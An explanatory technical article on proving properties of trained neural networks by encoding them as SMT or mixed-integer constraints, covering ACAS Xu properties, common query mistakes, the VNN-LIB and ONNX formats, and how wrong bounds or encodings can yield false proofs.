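# Verifying neural network properties by translating them into SMT or arithmetic constraints

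## What is proved when a solver verifies a neural network

Neural network verification mathematically proves how a trained network behaves on every input in some range, including inputs nobody has tried. In one family of methods, a program translates the network into equations and inequalities, adds constraints that describe a specific error, and passes the whole set to a solver, a general-purpose program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the network as encoded cannot make that error. Verification is most appealing where a rare mistake would have serious consequences, and the standard examples come from aircraft and industrial robots.

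### Networks, properties and why testing falls short

A feed-forward network takes a list of numbers and passes it through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's values by weights, sums them, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function. Most verification work concerns the ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Layer i computes vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢvᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where the matrix Wᵢ contains the layer's weights and the vector bᵢ contains its biases. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. Verification begins after training has set the weights, which then stay fixed.

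The field's best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined 45 networks from an early prototype. The networks were meant to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with less than 3 megabytes of weights. Each network has 300 ReLUs, five inputs that describe the position, heading and speed of the two aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

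A property here is a statement of the form "for every input in a region X, the output lies in a set Y". For ACAS Xu, one such statement is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, called a network safe if every input in a box gives an output between two thresholds. Their network predicted the position of a robot arm's hand, and every prediction had to stay inside the arm's safe region. Robustness is also a property of this form, where X is a small neighbourhood of one image and Y is the set of outputs that give the image its original label.

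Why not simply test? Earlier certification work on ACAS Xu ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient, since the networks are continuous functions and any failure may lie between the tested points. Three ReLUs are enough to build such a failure. The function

(h/d) · [ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − a − d) + ReLU(x − a − 2d)]

is zero everywhere except between a and a + 2d, where it rises to a peak of height h. Choose d small enough for the spike to fit between two neighbouring test points, and every test passes however large h is. Strictly speaking a computer can represent only finitely many inputs, but five 32-bit numbers have 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, about 10⁴⁸. Random sampling supports a different kind of statement, about how probable a failure is, and Pulina and Tacchella set it aside for that reason.

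### The central move, on one neuron

Take a network with a single neuron, f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1), with inputs between 0 and 1. The claim is that f(x) ≤ 1 for all of them. The query given to the solver contains the network, the input region and the negation of the claim:

- 0 ≤ x ≤ 1
- z = 2x − 1
- y = ReLU(z)
- y > 1

A solution to the query would be an input that violates the claim. The ReLU gives two cases to check. If it is active, then y = 2x − 1, so y > 1 requires x > 1, which is outside the input region. If it is inactive, then y = 0, which is not greater than 1. Neither case has a solution, so the solver returns UNSAT, for "unsatisfiable". The claim therefore holds for all of the infinitely many numbers between 0 and 1.

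If the claim were f(x) ≤ 0.9, any x above 0.95 in the active case would violate it. The solver would then return SAT ("satisfiable") and a counterexample such as x = 0.97, where f(x) = 0.94.

With n ReLUs, the same splitting produces up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Practical solvers depend on ruling out most of the cases without checking each one.

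### Two kinds of solver

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied when its atoms are statements about numbers or other data. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) includes a primer on the usual solver design, which combines two programs. A Boolean solver treats each inequality as true or false and finds an assignment that satisfies the formula's logical structure. An arithmetic solver then checks whether the chosen inequalities can hold together. If they can't, it returns the ones that conflict, and the Boolean solver excludes that combination and tries again. The search ends when an assignment passes the check or none remain. General-purpose solvers with this design perform poorly on neural networks. Katz and colleagues gave four of them eight simple ACAS Xu queries, with four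 hours for each. Two of the solvers answered two queries each, and the other two answered none. Reluplex, an SMT solver with ReLUs built in as a basic constraint, answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) comes from optimisation. Its constraints are linear, some variables must be whole numbers, and the solver usually maximises or minimises some quantity. Each ReLU that could be either active or inactive gets a variable that must be 1 (active) or 0 (inactive). The solver temporarily lets these variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy, and then branches on those that are still fractional in the solution. For the single neuron, it could maximise y and find that the largest value is 1, which settles the claim. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) treats a network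 as robust around an image exactly when the constraints describing a misclassified neighbour have no solution.

### What the answers mean

A SAT answer is easier to check than an UNSAT answer. It includes an input, and running the network on that input shows whether the violation is real. An UNSAT answer is a claim that no violating input exists, and by default it comes without a proof. Some verifiers can also produce a proof certificate that a separate program can check. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an optional mode of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. A solver can also run out of time before reaching either answer. On one ACAS Xu property, Reluplex returned UNSAT for 41 networks and timed out on the other four.

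A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query it accepts. Neither quality is enough on its own to make a verifier useful. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that searches for counterexamples by trial and error and reports "proved" whenever it finds none is complete but unsound. Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete. They reason about a relaxation, a looser set of constraints that allows every behaviour of the network and some behaviours it lacks. If the relaxation satisfies the property, so does the network; otherwise, the question stays open. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one.

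### Where the method came from

Leofante and colleagues trace the first attempts to the early 2000s, mostly for avionics, and call the 2010 work of Pulina and Tacchella seminal. Pulina and Tacchella's tool proved that the robot-arm network's output stayed within 0.575 metres of the origin and found a violation when the limit was 0.55 metres. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) gives the size of that network as six nodes. In 2017 both Reluplex and Ehlers's solver, Planet, built the active-or-inactive choice into the search itself instead of leaving it to a general solver. MILP encodings arrived in the same years. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) computed the largest input disturbance a classifier tolerates, and Tjeng and colleagues, whose final version appeared in 2019, handled networks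 with over 100,000 ReLUs. For one classifier of handwritten digits, they found a misclassified neighbour for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none. These results are now historical, as Marabou no longer uses the Reluplex procedure by default and many newer verifiers run on graphics processors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered the 2025 round of the field's yearly competition.

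### A theorem about a formula

Go back to the neuron and ask what the UNSAT answer established. It is this: no real numbers x, y and z satisfy the four constraints in the list. That is a theorem about a formula. The formula has no term for the file that holds the weights, the chip that runs the network or the aircraft that carries the chip. To get from the theorem to a running system, four further claims must hold:

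1. The query states the property that its author intended.
2. The constraints match the network.
3. The solver's answer is right.
4. The deployed network computes what the constraints encode.

Queries are easy to get wrong. Someone who forgets to negate the neuron's claim and writes y ≤ 1 will probably notice the mistake, because the solver returns SAT and gives x = 0 as a counterexample to a true statement. Swapping the input bounds to 1 ≤ x ≤ 0 may well go unnoticed, since no x satisfies them and the solver returns UNSAT for every property. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that VNN-LIB, the standard language for queries, leaves the negation to the person writing the query. A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics also takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. Roy, Antony and colleagues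 (2026) found in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 had no formal semantics, meaning no rule for deriving the exact mathematical problem from the text, and their version supplies one.

A property can also be written correctly and still be the wrong one to check. Katz and colleagues tested the property that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. They found that it could in 35 networks, but on inspection these networks were judged to be behaving acceptably, because they strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

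Whether the constraints match the network depends on file conversion. Engineers usually export a trained network to ONNX, a common file format, and the verifier builds its constraints from that file. If the neuron's trained weight was 2.0001 but the exporter wrote 2, the query is still UNSAT, even though the real neuron outputs 1.0001 at x = 1 and violates the claim. In larger networks, the mismatches concern how a layer pads the edges of an image, which axis of an array indexes the examples, or whether the exported graph includes a branch that the test run never took. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) observe in *TorchLean* that a certificate for the wrong padding convention certifies a different computation. ONNX gives limited help in deciding which interpretation is correct, because it has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation defined the convolution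 operator, the basic operation of image networks, in a single vague sentence.

The result also depends on the solver, a large program tuned for speed. Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact fractions were at least ten times slower. They monitored the accumulated error but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. Newer tools have problems too. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) tested popular verifiers on queries whose answers were known in advance, which ordinary benchmarks lack. It found several problems with numerical tolerances and one implementation bug. One remedy is to prove the verifier itself correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does this for the central engine of a verifier named VERAPAK,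 using the proof language Dafny. However, the proof is about a Dafny model of the engine, and only randomised tests link that model to the Python code that runs. The proof also does not cover the routines that plug into the engine and do the verifying.

The last claim concerns the machine that runs the network. Constraints over real numbers describe the network as a mathematical function, but the deployed network rounds at nearly every step. Rounding is harmless for the single neuron because doubling a binary number is exact and rounding cannot push a result of at most 1 above 1. A network that sums hundreds of products in an order that depends on the hardware has no such guarantee. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that every verifier they know of is sound at most for the mathematical function, and they prove that this soundness does not carry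 over to the deployed network. Cordeiro and colleagues find that most publications in the field assume that it does.

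## Stating the property as a query

To write a query, someone has to turn a sentence about behaviour into inequalities and then negate the part about the output. Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and gives three classes the scores y₀, y₁ and y₂. The highest score wins. At the input (0.6, 0.3) the classifier correctly picks class 0, and its owner wants the same answer whenever each input moves by at most 0.1. This is local robustness. The property is that every point in the box around (0.6, 0.3) gives y₀ > y₁ and y₀ > y₂. The query describes a point where that fails:

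- 0.5 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.7
- 0.2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.4
- (y₀, y₁, y₂) = f(x₀, x₁), where f is the network
- y₁ ≥ y₀ or y₂ ≥ y₀

The "and" in the property becomes an "or" in the query, because a single rival class with an equal or higher score violates the property. With ten classes, the last line would have nine alternatives. A solver can also check the alternatives one at a time, and the property then holds only if every one is UNSAT.

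### An ACAS Xu property in feet and radians

Katz and colleagues list ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks with their units. The third concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Its input region is a box in five dimensions:

| Input | Constraint | In other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | 457 to 549 metres |
| Angle to the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | within 3.4° of dead ahead |
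| Intruder's heading relative to own heading | at least 3.10 radians | within 2.4° of head-on |
| Own speed | at least 980 feet per second | 299 metres per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second | 293 metres per second |

The aircraft approach each other at roughly 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second apart, and the network must not advise "clear of conflict". In ACAS Xu the lowest score marks the best advisory, so the property is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest of the five scores. The negation is that its score is less than or equal to each of the other four. All four inequalities must hold at once, so the query joins them with "and", whereas the robustness query uses "or".

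The numeric bounds also specify details that the English sentence leaves out. Headings run from −π to π, so "at least 3.10" covers only headings between 3.10 and π. An intruder with a relative heading of −3.12 radians is also nearly head-on, but it lies outside the box. Katz and colleagues proved this property for all 42 networks they tried, but their proofs do not cover that intruder. Their sixth property, about intruders that are far away and not ahead, uses an "or" to join two separate ranges of angles because headings wrap around from π to −π.

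### Properties that compare two inputs

Some requirements concern a pair of inputs. A network is monotonic in an input if raising that input never lowers the output. For a cruise-control network, one might require that a larger gap to the car in front never reduces the suggested acceleration. The query contains two copies of the network, with the same weights and separate variables. The second copy gets a larger gap and otherwise identical inputs, and the last constraint requires its output to be lower than the first copy's.

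Stability, which matters for networks that estimate a quantity, limits how far the output can move when the input changes slightly. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) treats stability and robustness as requirements that engineers have to specify for such a network. Around one fixed input with output ŷ, the negated property is y > ŷ + δ or y < ŷ − δ, and the query needs only one copy of the network. If the limit has to hold around every input, the query again needs two copies. That doubles the number of ReLUs, and the inputs are no longer confined to the small box that keeps local robustness manageable. Katz and colleagues managed to prove this global version only for small networks.

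### Mistakes and how they show

The simplest mistake is to leave out the negation. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) illustrates version 1.0 of VNN-LIB with a cruise control example. The example's formula lists the ranges of the three inputs and then the desired acceleration, −3 ≤ y ≤ 1. In the yearly competition, however, a specification defines a counterexample, as Kaulen and colleagues explain, so there the formula would describe an input on which the network behaves well. Nearly every network has such an input, so the mistake usually shows up as a harmless counterexample, as it did for the single neuron.

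The dangerous case is a network that is always wrong. If it suggests an acceleration of 2 whatever the input, nothing satisfies −3 ≤ y ≤ 1, and the solver returns UNSAT, which looks like a proof. The correct last line is y < −3 or y > 1. (The example has a second slip. The sentence that explains the formula gives the range as −1 to 3, so an acceleration of 2 satisfies the sentence and violates the formula.)

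An incomplete negation is harder to notice. In the robustness query, someone may negate both inequalities but keep the "and", which gives y₁ ≥ y₀ and y₂ ≥ y₀. The scores (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) are a misclassification, but they don't satisfy this condition because y₂ is less than y₀. The solver can therefore return UNSAT for a network that is not robust.

Mixing units can make the input region empty, just as swapping bounds can. Suppose an engineer writes the ACAS Xu heading constraint in degrees, as ψ ≥ 177.6, in a query that also contains the legal range in radians, −3.141592 to 3.141592. No heading satisfies both constraints, so the solver returns UNSAT, just as it would for a property that is easy to prove. A quick check is to delete the output constraint and run the query again. Any input in the region satisfies the remaining constraints, so the answer must be SAT unless the region is empty.

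The choice between strict and non-strict inequalities determines how a query treats ties. Katz and colleagues describe their first property in words as a score "below" a threshold and define it formally as "at most 1500". *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) has < 1500 in the formula and ≤ 1500 in the code. These versions differ only if the score is exactly 1,500, but in a classifier the difference can be much larger. If a broken network's last layer has only zero weights and biases, every class always scores 0. The query with y₁ > y₀ or y₂ > y₀ is then UNSAT, and the network counts as perfectly robust. With ≥ in place of >, every input is a counterexample. An example printed by Cordeiro and colleagues requires the right class to score strictly higher than the others, while one from Alberti and colleagues accepts a tie. A counterexample with equal scores can show that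 a non-strict query is too severe, but nothing in the solver's result shows that a strict query is too lenient. The right choice depends on how the deployed software breaks ties.

Normalisation is a more common source of trouble, since engineers usually rescale a network's inputs and outputs for training. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, take rescaled distances rather than feet and return rescaled scores. Alberti and colleagues report that the output scaling subtracts 7.51888 and divides by 373.94992, which turns a threshold of 1,500 into about 3.991. Someone who copies 1,500 into the query is looking for a score of about 561,000 on the original scale, and the solver will almost certainly find none. The same mistake with the inputs moves the box to a different part of the input space, so the solver's answer is correct for the query as written but describes the wrong encounters. Running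 the network on one familiar input and comparing the result with the expected score exposes both errors.

Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for this distance between the values people care about and the vectors the network receives. Alberti and colleagues bridge it by writing the property in the original units and building the normalisation into the network file as extra operations. This makes verification slower. On the ten ACAS Xu properties, the verifier PyRAT proved six in the usual normalised form but only two in original units, and it timed out on the rest.

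It also means the verifier checks a file that nobody will deploy. Roy and colleagues raise the same objection to a common workaround for properties that involve several networks, or several copies of one. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB allowed only one network per query, so people first merged the networks into one ONNX file. If the merging tool connects the wrong output to the wrong input, the solver's answer is correct for the merged file but may not hold for the intended combination of networks. An UNSAT answer comes with no counterexample to try on the original files, so the only safeguard is to check the merge itself.

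### VNN-LIB, from version 1.0 to 2.0

Some errors come from the query language rather than the person using it. VNN-LIB 1.0 had no formal grammar, and Roy and colleagues found that solvers had implemented incompatible dialects. VNN-LIB 1.0 also had no way to specify whether the numbers in a query were real or 32-bit floating-point.

Without a formal definition, the description by Demarchi and colleagues leaves the numbering of array elements ambiguous. They allow an element to be named either by its position in each dimension or by its number in a single sequence of all the elements. They describe this sequence as row-major, which means it goes along each row in turn, but the formula they print goes down the columns. In an array of two rows and three columns, counting from zero, the second element of the first row is number 1 by the description and number 2 by the formula. Two tools could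 both follow the document and constrain different pixels of the same image.

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025. After a line with the version number, the robustness query for the three-class classifier would look like this:

```
(declare-network classifier
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [3]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.5))
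(assert (<= X[0] 0.7))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.2))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.4))
(assert (or (>= Y[1] Y[0]) (>= Y[2] Y[0])))
```

The declaration gives each input and output a name, a number type and a shape. A type checker can therefore reject X[2], which is outside the declared shape, before any solver starts. The rules also forbid comparing a 16-bit number with a 32-bit one. The type `real` lets the solver treat the network as a function over the real numbers, and whoever writes it acknowledges that the result may not hold for the network as executed. The solver may not do this when the type is `float32`. Roy and colleagues allowed `real` as a compromise because many existing solvers reason over the reals, and a standard that excluded them all would have been of little use.

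A query can now declare several networks. The keyword `equal-to` marks two of them as the same model file, as required for monotonicity, and `isomorphic-to` marks networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Solvers can then apply what they have deduced about one network to the other, which they cannot do when the networks are merged into one file. Queries can also refer to values inside the network.

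Giving queries a formal meaning was harder, because a VNN-LIB query refers to an ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing. Roy and colleagues deal with this by defining a "network theory", a list of everything that a model format has to supply. It includes the number types, the shapes of a model's inputs and outputs, the function that each model computes, and the meaning of operations such as + and ≤ on each type. They then define VNN-LIB relative to any such theory. A query is satisfiable if some input values make all its assertions true when each model computes the function the theory assigns to it. A new version of ONNX therefore needs a new theory but no change to VNN-LIB. The solver reads the ONNX version from the model file and should stop with an error if a query combines files with different versions.

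Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole definition in Agda, a programming language whose type checker can verify proofs. This rules out contradictions and gaps in the definition, and it gives others a basis for proving that their tools handle queries correctly. The Agda definition does not show that any existing solver follows the standard. Roy and colleagues report that several leading teams have committed to supporting version 2.0 and that the 2026 competition was to use it. Daggitt's announcement came with parsers for C++, Python and Julia, so solver developers no longer need to write their own.

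Several of the earlier mistakes remain possible. A query still describes a counterexample, so the user has to negate the property. The type checker also accepts contradictory bounds and thresholds on the wrong scale, because their types are correct.

### The part that ONNX has to supply

A network theory for ONNX needs a mathematical function for each operator, and Alberti and colleagues count 193 operators. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) notes that the operators' official definitions sometimes lack critical details. VNN-LIB 1.0 dealt with this by supporting only 21 operators, chosen partly because their behaviour was well enough understood.

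Since 2024, a working group has been preparing SONNX, a safety-related profile of ONNX that would give a subset of the operators a precise meaning. It does not appear to have been released. Roy and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no release date had been announced, and Jenn offered "initial results" in *W03.3 SONNX*, a talk at a 2026 conference on chip design. *Dependable AI* (2026), by Critical Software, a company in the group, describes two papers that make progress on parts of the profile. The first, SONNX's *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, specifies operators at two levels, a mathematical definition and an implementation, and proves that the implementation matches the definition, though its code covers only a subset of operators. The second applies the same approach to the graphs that connect operators.

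The engineers who built the helicopter weight estimator call the approach promising but say that using a finished profile would depend on qualified tools to import and export models and generate code. For their own system, they used standard ONNX to pass the model from one team to the next and extracted the weights with a Python script.

### Vehicle and CAISAR

Two languages let users state the requirement itself and have a compiler write the query. One is Vehicle, a functional language with "for all" and "there exists" built in. Its compiler negates the property, splits it into as many queries as it needs, sends them to a solver and combines the answers into a verdict on the original property. An array's size is part of its type, so an image of the wrong size causes a compile-time error. Users can also write the normalisation into the specification, where readers can check it.

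Vehicle can also export a property to Agda, where the user can prove things about the program around the network. *Vehicle* (2024) demonstrates this on a car controller in what it describes as a toy scenario. Whether such a proof makes a real car safe depends on much more than the network.

The underlying solvers limit what the language can express. According to Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, the documentation of an early version, a property cannot multiply two of its unknown inputs. It also cannot nest "there exists" inside "for all", which excludes even a simple statement such as "every output value is reached by some input". That version worked with only one solver, Marabou. It could store a fingerprint of each network file with the result, so that a later check would fail if the file had changed. The fingerprint did not cover changes made while the verifier was running.

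CAISAR builds on Why3, an established platform for verifying ordinary programs, and translates one specification for nine tools. It can load a dataset and check a property around every example in it. Since version 2.0, it can also combine several networks and parts of the specification into a single ONNX file, so that solvers limited to one network can handle the result. Solvers may still be unable to settle a property stated this way. Alberti and colleagues tried two properties that involve a pair of networks. For the first, where one network feeds the other, two of the three verifiers timed out after an hour and the third failed to prove it. For the second, which limits the difference between two networks' outputs, every verifier timed out.

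Being able to use several verifiers also helps users tell a tool's error from a fault in the network. When Alberti and colleagues ran the ACAS Xu properties in original units, the Python version of Marabou reported counterexamples to three properties that should have had none. If they had used only one verifier, they might have attributed those counterexamples to the network.

Cordeiro and colleagues see a trade-off between the two languages because Vehicle's types catch more errors, while CAISAR connects to more solvers. With either one, the compiler becomes part of the trusted base, which is the software and assumptions that must be right for the result to hold and that nothing else checks. A faulty compiler could drop a negation without warning, just as a person writing the query by hand might.

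### Boxes that contain more than the requirement meant

For ACAS Xu, every point in the input box represents a possible encounter between two aircraft. For many other networks, the box also contains points that are not possible inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no question encoded as 1 or 0. The exact constraint is "x = 0 or x = 1", but each such "or" adds to the solver's work, so people usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, which also allows values such as 0.97 that match neither answer.

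The problem is much larger for language. In safeNLP, a benchmark in the 2025 competition, a separate program turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of 30 numbers, which the network then classifies. The query puts a box around embeddings in this 30-dimensional space. Most points in such a box correspond to no sentence. A box 0.01 wide in each dimension and centred on values near 0.3 contains about 10¹⁶⁶ different combinations of 32-bit numbers. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty words, including nonsense. Even if all those strings landed in this box, they would account for fewer than one in 10⁷¹ of its points.

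An UNSAT answer is still useful, because it covers every sentence whose embedding lies in the box. A SAT answer is harder to interpret. The counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that the network misclassifies, but it may not be the embedding of any sentence, and the solver cannot check whether it is. A network can therefore fail verification because of errors that no user could trigger. The box can also be too small. If a rewording keeps a sentence's meaning but its embedding lies outside the box, the proof does not apply to it.

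Cordeiro and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the lack of a mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in practice. The usual substitute is a small region around each example in the training data. A person can look at an altered image and judge whether it still shows the same thing, but cannot do the same with 30 numbers from an embedding.

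## Translating the network into constraints

A query also has to describe the network. The weighted sums are easy, because each one is already a linear equation that a solver accepts as it stands. The ReLU isn't linear, and the worth of the solver's answer depends on how the encoding handles it. A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is large enough to show the differences:

- −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
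- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₁ = ReLU(z₁)
- z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = ReLU(z₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂

At the input (1, 0), both sums are 1 and y = 2. The property is that y stays below 2.5 for every input in the square, so the query adds the negation, y ≥ 2.5.

### The ReLU as a choice between two cases

SMT solvers accept "or", so the encoding can follow the definition of the ReLU. An online tutorial, *SMT and MILP Solvers for Verification*, gives the usual form, which the query contains once for each neuron:

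(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0)

Each value of z meets the condition on only one side, and that side determines h. The solutions of the constraints are therefore exactly the network's input-output pairs. If the solver works correctly, UNSAT means that the property holds for the network computed in real arithmetic, without rounding, and SAT comes with a genuine counterexample. Solvers can decide every formula of this kind given enough time, so the method is sound and complete.

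The formula is easy to get slightly wrong. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) defines the ReLU by two conditions: h = z if and only if z > 0, and h = 0 if and only if z ≤ 0. When z = 0, the second condition requires h = 0. That makes h equal to z, which the first condition allows only when z > 0. No value of h satisfies both conditions, so the formula excludes every input that gives some neuron z = 0. In the worked example, these inputs are the two diagonals of the square. The claim that y is positive whenever x₁ ≥ 0 fails only at (0, 0), where y = 0. The formula has no solution at that point, so even a perfect solver would return UNSAT and wrongly confirm the claim. Replacing each "if and only if" with "if" corrects the formula, and the paper's theorems still hold.

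Two exact encodings can also differ in speed. Wu and colleagues explain that Marabou adds an extra variable to each constraint of this type. For a ReLU, this amounts to defining s = h − z, requiring h ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0, and stating the choice as "h ≤ 0 or s ≤ 0". Picking a case then only changes a bound on an existing variable, so the solver no longer has to add an equation and rebuild its working table. Wu and colleagues found that this cut the running time of Marabou's linear-arithmetic engine by more than half.

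If a solver accepts products of variables, the equation h·s = 0 expresses the same choice without an "or". The tutorial points out that this doesn't make the problem easier, because the resulting region is not convex. (A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) The tutorial then proposes h·s ≤ 0 as a looser, convex version, but the two constraints are equivalent because neither h nor s can be negative.

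### The ReLU as a 0/1 variable

A MILP solver requires all its constraints to hold at once, so it can't take the "or" directly. The encoding replaces it with a variable a for each ReLU, which must be 0 or 1. It also needs two numbers, l and u, such that l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the region:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

In the worked example, z is the sum or difference of two numbers between −1 and 1, so it lies between −2 and 2. With l = −2 and u = 2, the last two constraints become h ≤ 2a and h ≤ z + 2(1 − a).

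To prove that this encoding is exact, take the two values of a in turn.

If a = 1, the fourth constraint becomes h ≤ z. Together, h ≤ z and h ≥ z give h = z, and h ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. The third constraint adds only that z ≤ u. Setting a = 1 therefore allows every z from 0 to u, with h = z.

If a = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, which together with h ≥ 0 gives h = 0. The second constraint then requires z ≤ 0 and the fourth requires z ≥ l, so z can take any value from l to 0.

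Together, the two settings allow every z from l to u and pair each one only with h = ReLU(z). Both settings allow z = 0, and both give h = 0 there. As long as l and u are correct, the MILP encoding has the same solutions as the SMT encoding, so a verifier that uses it is equally sound and complete.

The proof must show that the constraints allow the correct value of h and no others. The tutorial's version shows that for each z some value of a gives the correct h, but it doesn't check the other value of a. If a = 0 had allowed h = 0 for a positive z, the encoding would have included behaviour that the network doesn't have.

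Unlike the SMT form, this encoding needs bounds. Sälzer and Lange (2022) note in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that suitable bounds are guaranteed to exist only if the query limits every input. They use slightly different inequalities, in which the 0/1 variable is 1 when the neuron is inactive, so anyone combining constraints from two sources has to check which convention each follows.

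### Three upper bounds on y

Interval arithmetic, the simplest kind of bound propagation, bounds y by computing a range for each neuron from the ranges in the layer before it. Each z lies between −2 and 2, so each h lies between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. Since 4 is more than 2.5, this bound does not prove the property. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic ignores that both neurons depend on the same x₂. In fact, h₁ reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h₂ only at (1, −1), so they cannot both equal 2 for the same input.

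A tighter bound comes from the linear relaxation of the MILP constraints, in which a may take any value between 0 and 1. The constraint h ≤ 2a gives 2a ≥ h, and substituting this into h ≤ z + 2 − 2a gives h ≤ z + 2 − h, or

h ≤ z/2 + 1

Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, this line forms a triangle around the ReLU's graph, with corners at z = −2, 0 and 2. For general bounds the line is h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). Adding the inequality for the two neurons gives

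y ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

because z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁. The relaxation really does reach 3, at the input (1, 0) with h₁ = h₂ = 1.5 and both a's at 0.75. So the query with y ≥ 2.5 has a solution in the relaxed constraints, but it is not a counterexample. Running the network on (1, 0) gives y = 2.

The exact maximum takes four cases:

| Active ReLUs | Value of y | Largest value in the square |
|---|---|---|
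| Both | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Only h₁ | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Only h₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

No case gets above 2, so the query is UNSAT and the property holds. The case analysis is the only one of the three calculations that proves this. Solvers organise such cases as a tree so they can discard many at once.

Some relaxations are tighter because they relate neurons to each other instead of treating each one separately. The tutorial describes one based on semidefinite programming, which adds variables for the products of neuron values. Networks with tens of neurons are already challenging for this technique, according to the tutorial, and an ACAS Xu network has 300.

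The input region determines whether a neuron needs two cases. If x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5, both sums lie between 0 and 1.5, so both ReLUs are always active, y is 2x₁, and no 0/1 variable is necessary. Verifiers therefore put a lot of effort into computing bounds. Wu and colleagues list seven analyses in Marabou that do this, the most computationally demanding of which solve small MILP problems. For smaller networks, the 2025 competition winner, α,β-CROWN, can also tighten bounds by bound propagation and then pass them to a MILP solver, according to its developers' description in the report by Kaulen and colleagues.

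### How a wrong bound produces a false proof

Suppose a bug in one of these analyses sets u to 0.7 for both neurons instead of 2. The third constraint becomes h ≤ 0.7a, so neither h can exceed 0.7 and y can't exceed 1.4. A query to check whether y stays below 1.5 is then UNSAT, even though y = 2 at (1, 0).

When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, z₁ is 1, so the constraints require h₁ ≥ 1. They also require h₁ ≤ 0.7 if a = 1 and h₁ ≤ 0 if a = 0. Both upper bounds contradict h₁ ≥ 1, so the constraints exclude this input. They also exclude every other input where x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂ exceeds 0.7, a region that covers 40% of the square. The MILP solver's answer is correct for the constraints it received, which have no solution with y ≥ 1.5.

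Rerunning the query without the output constraint exposes an empty input region, but it doesn't catch this error. The other 60% of the square still has solutions, so the solver returns SAT, as it should. A better test is to fix the inputs at a known point and ask the solver for any y. At (1, 0), it returns UNSAT for the faulty constraints, even though the network has an output for every input.

Such tests catch large errors more easily than small ones. If u is 1.99 instead of 2, the constraints exclude only two corners of the square, about one part in 40,000 of its area. A verifier would still wrongly conclude that h₁ stays below 1.995, although h₁ is 2 at (1, 1). Programs that compute bounds in floating-point arithmetic can make much smaller errors than this, so they have to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

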